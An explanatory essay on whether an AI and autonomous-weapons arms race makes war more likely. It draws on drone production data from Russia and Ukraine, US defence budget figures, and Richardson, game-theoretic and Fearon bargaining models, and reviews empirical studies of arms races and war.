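# Whether an AI arms race makes war more likely, and what changes when several states build autonomous weapons

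## What is an AI arms race, and is one under way?

"AI arms race" commonly refers to competition between states to put artificial intelligence (AI) to military use. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that such a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Both critics and supporters of military AI have used the phrase freely since then. The fear is that this competition will make war more likely. People debating this often confuse the one-sided case, in which only one party to a dispute has autonomous weapons, with the two-sided case, in which both do. An argument that holds in the first case may fail in the second.

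### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and AI that gives advice

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the report of a Harvard study group, gives nearly the same definition for what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapon systems. States have been discussing the regulation of these systems since 2013. A few such weapons are old. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described some of them in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that countries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once a warship's crew switches this mode on, the system detects and shoots down missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle one by one. Militaries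 have seldom used these modes in combat.

A drone is any uncrewed vehicle, whether remotely steered, partly autonomous or wholly autonomous. Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are steered remotely. The typical one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into its target using video from its camera. Radio jamming can cut the link between the pilot and the drone, causing it to crash.

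Engineers on both sides have responded with an intermediate design called "last-mile targeting". The pilot clicks on an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying at it even if the connection fails, according to the Kyiv Independent. Because a person has chosen the target, this is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above. In March 2025, drones with this feature could fly themselves for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to the analyst Kateryna Bondar, whose findings Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The vast majority of Ukrainian drones lacked the feature.

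A third use of AI is to suggest targets to people, who order the strikes. The American Maven system picks out possible targets in surveillance data, and the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel do the same with satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Such systems can speed up a war and mislead a commander, but they raise different questions from weapons that attack by themselves.

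The extent of full autonomy in the fighting in Ukraine is hard to establish. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI did separate jobs such as recognising targets and navigating, but that the systems typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides already had this capability but did not use it widely, and that he expected adoption to grow within 18 months. By October 2026, Vasyl Martyshchenko was reporting in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") on Ukrainian drones that do all of this without an operator. Nobody has published a reliable count of these drones, and the production figures below do not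 separate them from piloted ones.

### Does the competition fit the definition?

In an arms race, two or more rival states build up arms unusually fast in response to one another. A state that rearms quickly for reasons unrelated to a rival is not in an arms race, and neither are two rivals that replace old equipment at the usual pace.

Scharre has argued for years that military AI fails this test. Scharre's first point, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and armies will use it for many things besides firing weapons. The second point is that spending on it is small. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes the spending as "relatively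 modest" and the pursuit of AI as a continuation of the decades in which armed forces took up computers and networks. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. On this view, states are in an "adoption competition", whose outcome depends more on whose organisation learns to use the technology well than on who has it first.

Global figures from before 2024 are consistent with the claim about size. The Belfer Center report cites estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Even the 2028 figure is under 3% of what the United States alone has requested for defence in fiscal 2027. But a doubling in one year is fast, and whether a buildup counts as an arms race depends on its speed.

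The American defence budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, seems at first to refute Scharre. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a broader total of $75 billion for drones and defences against them, or 5% of a $1.5 trillion defence request.

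Neither sum measures spending on AI alone, however. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the money was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and that the request consolidated oversight of them for the first time. Some of the 240-fold increase therefore probably comes from regrouping work that other offices used to pay for. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the breakdown; the shares of the total request are calculated by division.

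| Part of the $53.6 billion | Billion dollars | Share of the $1.5 trillion request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 1.1% |
| Defences against uncrewed systems | 14.4 | 1.0% |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 | 0.9% |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that coordinate with one another) | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 0.3% |

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for autonomy. The other lines and programmes elsewhere in the budget surely include more AI spending, so the true share is higher than 0.3%, but nothing in the request shows that it is far above Scharre's 1%.

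It is also unclear how much of the money will arrive. All but $1 billion of the group's request depended on reconciliation, a procedure by which the Senate can pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June, senators in charge of spending doubted that another such bill for defence would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* instead adds about $92 billion to the discretionary request for a list of priorities that includes drones, and says that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot sustain them. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, though it is unclear whether this was the same money. He spoke of building one-way attack drones by the hundreds of thousands this year and by the millions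 later.

Then the Democrats won control of Congress. Pentagon officials are still pressing on with a fast build-up, but the budget for it looks less certain. *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026) listed Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command among the projects that could collapse without funding. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability, although a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already said that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones, according to *Pentagon may 'sacrifice'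 traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026).

Russia and Ukraine have already scaled up drone production. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukrainian output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, compared with about 100,000 combat drones a year in the United States. Figures for 2026 vary with who gives them and what they count as a drone. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed an annual output of 10 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, published in late November, gives the most recent estimate, 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year. That agrees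 fairly well with the capacity of more than 8 million reported by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that deliveries to the ministry were almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, though this figure measures procurement, not production as the headline states.

RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reports a Ukrainian General Staff estimate that Russia plans more than 7 million FPV drones for 2026, 3 million more than the year before, which would be an increase of about three quarters. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, Russia also makes about 10,000 larger, long-range drones a month, including unarmed decoys. These figures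 all come from Ukrainian officials, who are asking allies for help and so have a reason not to understate the threat.

There is also good evidence that each side is responding to the other. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its forces for uncrewed systems, and Russia copied it. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the Russian branch at 80,000 troops, with a plan to double it in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi: Russia produces over 400 long-range drones daily*). In May he added that Russia was deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian strike drones (Romanenko 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). Ukrainian teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights learned to shoot down Russia's slow propeller-driven drones, so from the summer of 2026 Russian planners shifted production to jet-powered models that fly at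 400 to 500 km/h. Zelensky says Russia has set aside $12 billion for next year for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area before diving on a target (Fratsyvir 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

The drone competition between Russia and Ukraine is an arms race by any ordinary definition, with two reservations. First, it is mainly a race in piloted drones, though McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) argues that the war is pushing both countries towards autonomous ones, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia moving the same way. Second, the war caused the race, which took off after the full-scale invasion of 2022, so the race isn't evidence that arms races cause wars.

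The biggest gap in the evidence is Chinese spending. China publishes no budget line for military AI that outsiders could compare with the American one, and figures from both countries are needed to support a claim that they are racing. China's leadership did make "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technology across the armed forces, an official goal in 2020, as part of a military modernisation due by 2035. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with the state's security bodies, which should make it easier to move civilian AI into military use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

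Scharre's argument holds up well for AI as a whole but less well for autonomous weapons, which are weapons rather than a general-purpose technology like electricity. Budget share is also a poor gauge of an arms race in these weapons, because the part that makes a drone more autonomous can be very cheap. The Kyiv Independent reports that one Ukrainian firm sells AI vision modules for FPV drones at roughly $70 each, so a million of them would cost $70 million, or about 0.005% of a $1.5 trillion budget. Those modules do only last-mile targeting. Software that finds targets unaided costs more to develop, but almost nothing to copy. A state could therefore make its whole drone force more autonomous while AI stayed near 1% of spending. For the United States and China, "adoption competition" is probably still the safer description as of December 2026, but it would become hard to defend if Congress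 funded the American plan and China visibly responded.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. Suppose one state buys thousands of attack drones purely to deter an invasion. Its neighbour cannot be sure of that intention, so it buys drones too, and the first state is now less secure than before. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Mathematical models of arms races start from this cycle. The dilemma is worse when the same weapons serve for both attack and defence, and when the offence-defence balance favours attack, meaning that the same military effort gains more by attacking than by defending. AI can add pressure to test less as well as to buy more. *AI and International Stability* describes how a military that suspects its rival of rushing a system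 into service may cut short its own trials, as competitive pressure may have hurried the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. The result would be "a 'race to the bottom' on safety", which could happen even without a rise in spending.

### War as a failure to bargain

The Cold War was a heavily armed rivalry that ended without a direct war between the superpowers. Any theory linking arms to war therefore has to explain why two governments would fight when both could see that fighting is ruinous. The standard framework for this comes from political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

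Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. If they instead split the prize, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. A does better than it would by fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B does better if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both states are therefore better off with any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. These splits make up the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total losses from war, so if war causes any losses, there is some deal that both would prefer.

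Suppose *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.25, and the war would destroy the remaining 0.25. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting. At 0.6, A gains 0.1 and B gains 0.15. If a new weapon cut the damage war does to A from 0.1 to 0.02, A would refuse anything below 0.58, and the range would shrink from 0.25 to 0.17. In this model, less damaging war leaves less room for a deal, but something else still has to go wrong before either side fights.

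Fearon named three things that can prevent a deal, one of which is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and resolve (how much cost it will bear to get its way), and each has a reason to exaggerate both. Suppose war would still cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, but A believes it would win with probability 0.8 while B puts A's chance at only 0.5. A will then accept nothing below 0.7, and B will concede nothing above 0.65. No deal is acceptable to both, because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the war's total cost of 0.25.

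Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's tanks and aircraft but can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Demonstrating the algorithm in peacetime might show which is better, but it could also teach the rival how to defeat it. Scharre also gave the opposite argument, that AI may improve surveillance so much that states judge each other more accurately and find it harder to prepare a surprise attack. The example was early 2022, when American intelligence foresaw the Russian invasion of Ukraine and shared the evidence with allies. Russia invaded anyway, so the example is weak evidence that transparency prevents war.

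Bargaining also fails when a state cannot commit to keeping a deal. Suppose B is building weapons that will cut A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.3, and A expects B to reopen the settlement once the weapons are ready. The most B would concede then is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 that A can expect from fighting today. B may promise never to exploit its new strength, but no court or police force can make a state keep that promise. Unless B can give A enough in the meantime to make up the difference, A has a reason to start a preventive war, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

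The remaining cause of bargaining failure is a prize that the parties cannot divide, such as a holy site or a throne. If A's share in the example can only be 0 or 1, no possible split falls within the bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.75. Fearon gave this cause the least weight because states can usually trade something else to even out the result. The kind of weapon they own has little to do with whether a prize can be divided.

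### Three outcomes to keep apart

"More war" can mean that more conflicts start, that conflicts escalate more in scale or violence once they have begun, or that wars last longer and kill more people. The bargaining model mostly addresses the first. Scholars who study the onset of conflict count both wars and militarised disputes, which are recorded cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Most of these disputes stay far short of war.

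The same weapon may make a war less likely to start but longer once it does. Scharre told Rodriguez that soldiers in Ukraine report they can no longer gather forces for an assault, because drones see them and the defenders get ready, and this helps to keep the front where it is. A government that expected such a stalemate might hesitate to invade, but once a war has begun, the stalemate can keep it going for years.

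## What do models of arms races predict?

The oldest mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who in 1919 published his first attempt to put the causes of war into equations. The model describes the cycle behind the security dilemma and predicts where it leads. It leaves out the choice of whether to attack, which later models added.

### Richardson's equations

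Let *x* be state A's level of arms and *y* state B's. Richardson wrote the rate at which each changes as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The constant *k* is A's reaction to its rival, meaning how many units A adds per year for each unit B holds. The constant *a* is "fatigue", the extent to which the burden of A's existing arms holds back further growth. The last term, *g*, is grievance, a fixed hostility that would make A arm even against an unarmed neighbour. B has its own versions, *l*, *b* and *h*. (Here *a* and *b* have nothing to do with the war losses in the bargaining example.)

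If the two states are identical and start with equal arms, *x* always equals *y*, and the first equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *g* − (*a* − *k*)*x*. When *a* is larger than *k*, growth slows as arms pile up and stops at *g*/(*a* − *k*). When *a* is smaller than *k*, the fatigue term is always smaller than the fear term, and arms grow without limit. For states that differ, arms levels settle only if *ab* exceeds *kl*.

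Suppose *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, with both states starting from nothing. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real rivalry.

| Fatigue *a* | Arms after 10 years | Arms after 20 years | Final level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 13.0 | 34.4 | none, grows without limit |

Halving fatigue from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the final level of arms six times as high. In the second row, arms are still rising after 20 years, so someone watching two states arm steadily for a decade would find it hard to tell whether the race would level off.

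Cheap machines can be modelled as a reduction in fatigue, *a*. If a $500 drone does the work of a far more expensive missile and needs no crew on board, each unit of military capability places less burden on the budget and the population. This applies only if *x* measures capability. A billion dollars is as heavy a burden as before, so *a* stays the same if *x* measures money. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson never fixed what the variables measure, and that *a* could equally stand for bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state moves towards a target. Whether the race runs away also depends on the gap between *a* and *k*, so cheap drones would not produce a runaway race if each one alarmed the rival correspondingly less.

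Governments also act on old information. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) had each state respond to both sides' past levels of arms, to account for the time taken by intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building. They proved that a long enough delay makes the balance unstable even when *ab* exceeds *kl*. For identical states, the threshold simplifies to π/(2(*a* + *k*)), which is 2.2 years when *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2. With a longer delay, any small difference in their arms grows into ever wider swings, with the two states alternating in the lead.

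The model's main limit is that it predicts only levels of arms. Smith quotes a verdict that "no decision to use force per se appears in the model". Richardson suggested that runaway growth in arms could lead to war, but it could also lead to bankruptcy, and the equations don't rule out a war between two lightly armed states. He described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

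Arms race models fit real military spending poorly. Spending by India and Pakistan followed such a model fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but seems to have stopped doing so around the time both became nuclear powers. Even a good fit would not show that two countries were arming in response to each other, because their budgets can also rise together when each has a strong arms lobby at home or when both fear a third state.

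### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory models arming as a choice. In the simplest version, two states each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The predicted outcome depends on how they rank the four possible combinations, and two rankings dominate the literature. In both, higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
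| --- | --- | --- |
| It arms and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival arms | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The columns differ only in whether a state would rather be the only one armed or have nobody armed.

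In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does one point better by arming whatever its rival does, so proof of the rival's good intentions gives it no reason to hold back. Restraint has to come from different payoffs, such as penalties for cheating, or from repetition, where a state that arms today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. In the stag hunt, a state does best to hold back if its rival does, but it may doubt that the rival will. With the payoffs above, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reassurance, inspections and open budgets can therefore be enough, without changed payoffs or repetition.

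In the stag hunt, the worse it is to be the only unarmed state, the more confident a state must be that the other will stay unarmed before it does the same. If being the only unarmed state means conquest, worth −5 instead of 1, the required confidence rises from 50% to 87.5%. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria was surrounded by strong powers and had to react to every disturbance.

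Governments sometimes reason this way in writing. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build and end up poorer but no less safe. It recommended building and did not mention the fourth case, in which neither builds, although that outcome might have made restraint attractive.

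Analysts disagree about which game best describes the AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China towards AI of general human ability as a prisoner's dilemma played once, and finds that the two end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because they think the race itself would endanger both countries. Neither analysis is about drones, and a state could easily want to be the only one with a drone fleet while seeing superintelligence as dangerous to everyone.

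The prisoner's dilemma probably fits autonomous weapons better, at least for a state that wants to change a border. Jervis also noted that the dilemma weakens when arms compete with pressing needs at home, because a state then gains less overall from exploiting a rival and gives up more by racing. Cheap weapons strengthen the dilemma because they take less money from those needs.

### Spirals and failures of deterrence

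Both games assume that each state knows what the other wants. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* examines cases where states are wrong about this. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the book's two models, the spiral model and the deterrence model, as "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a state adopts a policy that it expects to make the other side comply, but the policy helps cause a war.

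In the spiral model, the states' real differences are small enough to settle, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. One arms or makes threats to discourage attack, the other takes this as proof of aggressive intent, and both become less willing to compromise. In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor and underestimates how willing the others are to fight. Concessions reinforce this mistake, and the aggressor keeps making demands until the others resist. adambrown.info's summary, *Jervis war and misperception*, links the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second.

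The same purchase of 100,000 attack drones is a mistake in one model and a necessity in the other, and the correct choice depends on the rival's aims, which the buyer cannot observe directly. Better intelligence would reduce misperception but may not prevent a spiral, because states that understand each other well today can still rationally fear what a future government will do with the weapons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call these spirals of security competition "tragic" and reserve the term "spiral model" for those caused by misperception.

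### Fearon's model of arming and attacking

Fearon, whose bargaining model the previous section described, thought all the earlier models of arms races missed something essential. States in Richardson's model make no choices, and states in the prisoner's dilemma never use their weapons. Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) lets states build up arms over many rounds and attack in any of them.

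In each round, both states receive an income and simultaneously decide whether to spend part of it on one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms do not wear out. A war eliminates the loser, and from then on the winner receives its own income plus a gain from the conquered state. The gain is larger when the winner values the territory more and the war costs less. A round represents how long a state can build arms before its rival notices and reacts, which is often called breakout time.

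In the simplest model, an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least *m* times the defender's arms. Two equal states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each state therefore stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). Each builds one unit if attackers need three times the defender's arms, two if they need twice as many, three if they need 1.5 times as many, and 11 if they need 1.1 times as many. If equal numbers were enough to win, the race would never end.

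In this model, a state deters attack once it has so many arms that an unseen round of building by its rival would not make attacking worthwhile. Between equals, the build-up is wasteful but safe, and a state that fails to keep up risks being attacked. But if building enough arms to deter an attack would cost too much, both states prefer to fight immediately, with even odds.

According to Fearon, this early war is more likely when attackers have an advantage, because that lengthens the race. It is also more likely when war costs less, which makes fighting more attractive and also lengthens the race. Cheaper arms have no clear effect, since the states need more rounds but each round costs less. The table applies his formulas to two equal states that each have an income of 1 per round and value next round's payoffs at 90% of today's. A state's chance of victory is its share of the two sides'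 total arms. The first row is Fearon's own example.

| Cost of a round of arms | Winner's gain per round | Rounds to a stable level | What the states do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3 | Build, then stay at peace |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4 | Build, then stay at peace |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 4 | Fight at once |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 5 | Build, then stay at peace |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 8 | Fight at once |

Autonomous weapons could change the first two columns by making a unit of force cheaper and putting fewer of a state's own soldiers at risk. In this example, peace holds when the price of arms falls by four fifths, but a small rise in the winner's gain ends it. If both change, the outcome depends on which change is larger. So the low price of drones, which drives the race in Richardson's model, is not the main danger here.

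The states in this model would also find it hard to avoid early war by negotiating, because neither can commit to keeping a deal. Neither could safely rely on a division of territory until it had built up its arms to the stable level, which costs too much.

For the same reason, Fearon doubted that treaties could stop a build-up before it reached the stable level. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheated state can retaliate in the next round, but in his model it may no longer exist. Inspection agreements could still help, because faster detection shortens breakout time and lowers the stable level. Autonomy makes detection harder, since a software update could improve a whole fleet before the other side noticed.

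### Unequal rivals

War can break out during an arms race when the two sides have different goals. Suppose one state wants territory and the other only wants to be left alone. If the defensive state were certain to arm, the expansionist state would have no reason to. But if the expansionist state didn't arm, the defensive state would have no reason to either, and arming would then become worthwhile for the expansionist. No predictable pair of choices is stable, so each side has to guess what the other will do.

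If only the defensive state builds, the race ends in peace. If only the expansionist state builds, it attacks or extracts concessions. If both build, they must make the same guess again at a higher level of arms, and this repeats until they reach the stable level.

Fearon calculated the chance of war under five sets of assumptions. In all five, two rounds of building by both sides were enough for stability. The overall chance of war was only about 0.2% to 1.5%, because the defensive state nearly always armed first and the race stopped there. But if the race continued until both sides had built one unit, the chance of war ranged from 2.5% to 46%. Fearon's intuition is that a defensive state is more willing to risk not building when both sides have more arms, since it would be more likely to survive an attack. Reducing the cost of arms from 0.5 to 0.4 of a round's income cut the overall chance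 of war from 1.5% to 0.5%.

The prediction changes when one state builds faster than its rival. If both want territory and the winner's gain is 0.8, a state that produces over 25% more per round attacks immediately, since matching its rival unit for unit would never improve its odds. With a smaller lead, both are certain to build at first, and the guessing starts later. This part of the analysis, which Fearon called preliminary, suggests that a lasting difference in drone production could be more dangerous than high production on both sides. But a state that has fallen behind may give way without a fight.

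Fearon also tried a version in which neither state knows whether the other is expansionist. Each starts with one unit of arms, and peace would be stable if each had two. If arms again cost half a round's income, a purely defensive state arms when it puts the chance that its rival is expansionist above about 8%. If they cost only a tenth of its income, the threshold falls to 1.7%. Nearly everyone then arms, so arming reveals nothing about a state's aims, and peace holds. If arms are so expensive that defensive states don't buy more, two defensive states save their money, but one that faces an expansionist gets attacked. This is nearly the opposite of what the spiral model predicts. Cheap weapons lead to more arming out of suspicion but less war, provided that the weapons deter and that arming does not itself make the other side more hostile.

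### A simulation of autonomous forces

None of these models deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, develops one that does, and *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) presents the results in a NATO journal. The model derives from Richardson's equations and uses system dynamics, which tracks stocks such as drones and personnel and the flows that increase or reduce them. It covers uncrewed systems whose autonomy rises over time, so only some of them would count as autonomous weapons.

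The model has a dominant state, A, and a rising state, B. A starts out richer, with more and better systems, but B's economy usually grows faster. Each state estimates the other's fleet, with an error of up to 25% either way. It then decides how much superiority it wants and buys accordingly. Money spent on operators can't be spent on machines. Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years, with different values for budgets, delays, technology and staffing in each run.

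A run of the model counted as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of runs met this threshold, although the article's abstract says "most". In about four fifths of these races, both states raised spending that fast. The model does not include war, so a state finished "ahead" if it had the larger fleet after weighting for quality. The dominant state finished ahead in 26% of the races and in 50% of the other runs.

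Races were more common when both states adjusted quickly to each other. In the model this adjustment took between 0.7 and 2 years, and Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party might calm a race by persuading both states to respond more slowly. This seems to contradict Faria and Martynyuk, who find that delay breaks the balance. The likely explanation is that the two models slow states down in different ways. In the simulation, a slow state changes its plans gradually, which amounts to a weaker reaction, while in the delay equations a state reacts at full strength to outdated figures. If so, it would be sensible for states to respond mildly and use current information.

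Wilmes also tested limiting autonomy so that a machine acts only after a person approves. Races fell from 40% of runs to 29%, but the dominant state's share of victories in those races fell from 26% to 12%. Once the two states could no longer compete on quality, they competed on numbers, which favored the rising state. When the dominant state instead cut off its rival's money, skilled staff and components, races fell to 10% of runs and the dominant state won 87% of them. The model assumes that such interference always succeeds and provokes nothing worse than interference in return.

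The percentages deserve little weight. In two thirds of the races, at least one state spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes herself treats as extreme. Her method for finding the conditions behind races accounted for only about a quarter of them.

The most quoted result is that a dominant state can lose if it insists on much human control. It often lost in runs where it needed many more operators than its rival, because it spent money on them that could have bought machines. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Wilmes gave the dominant state 0.5 to 10 operators per system and the rising state 0.01 to 2, and set a higher cost per operator for the dominant state. At the midpoints of these ranges, staffing the same fleet costs the dominant state about 14 times as much. Roughly a factor of five comes from needing more operators, and the rest comes from paying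 them more, which has nothing to do with the ethical case for human control. The model also assumes that a system is more effective the more autonomous it is, and it includes no benefit from operators catching a machine's mistakes.

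## Did past arms races end in war?

Some models predict that building up arms prevents wars and others that it causes them, so political scientists have turned to the historical record. Most of them check whether militarised disputes became wars more often when both states had been arming fast beforehand. Interest in the question peaked during the Cold War. Coe and Dalton (2023) write that scholars of conflict have otherwise largely neglected arming and arms races.

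### Wallace's count and its critics

The debate grew rapidly after *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending, calculated how fast it was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' rates to get a score that was meant to be high only if both were expanding quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with a high score (82%) and only 3 of the other 71 (4%).

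Critics first attacked Wallace's index, which multiplies the two states' rates of growth in spending. If one state raises its spending by 20% a year and the other by 2%, they score 40, while two states that each raise it by 5% score 25. So a build-up by only one state could score higher than a race between two. Wallace also never published the scores, and others could not reproduce them.

The second objection concerned the world wars, which supplied most of Wallace's positive cases. Wallace split each many-sided war into pairs of states, so a war between two groups of three powers would count as nine wars, even though the fighting had a single origin. Most of the powers had been arming beforehand, so one event could look like nine separate confirmations. Wallace's table even had an entry for the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the Second World War began.

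Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted the serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 again. He treated a many-sided dispute as one, and counted a build-up as an arms race only if both states' spending grew faster than a set threshold. War followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after an arms race (25%) and 10 of the other 74 (14%), so 10 of the 13 wars had no arms race before them. If arms races made no difference, a gap in rates this wide would still appear by chance about three times in ten.

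Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, reviewed this exchange and added the results of Mike Horn, who applied a third measure of arms races to the same disputes. War followed at most 9 of 15 races in Horn's six-year version and 6 of 13 in the twelve-year version. Morrow concluded that disputes after an arms race become wars more often than other disputes, but far less often than Wallace had found.

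### Larger samples

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by applying Diehl's and Horn's measures to different lists of disputes. The link between races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination. One test applied Diehl's measure to all militarised disputes between major powers. Of the 53 that followed a race, 14 became wars (26%), against 17 of the other 204 (8%). If races and war were unrelated, about 6 of the 53 would be expected to become wars, and chance would produce a gap this wide only about three times in 10,000. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed the results little.

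Sample also looked for wars that began later, and found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without war were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. Those races are hard to call peaceful, though any five-year window will also include some wars unrelated to the earlier build-up.

In their reply, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that more two-way tables of this kind would only prolong the controversy. They said researchers still had to find out whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely share a cause with it. They called for tests that include more variables, cover minor powers as well as major ones, and rely less on spending data.

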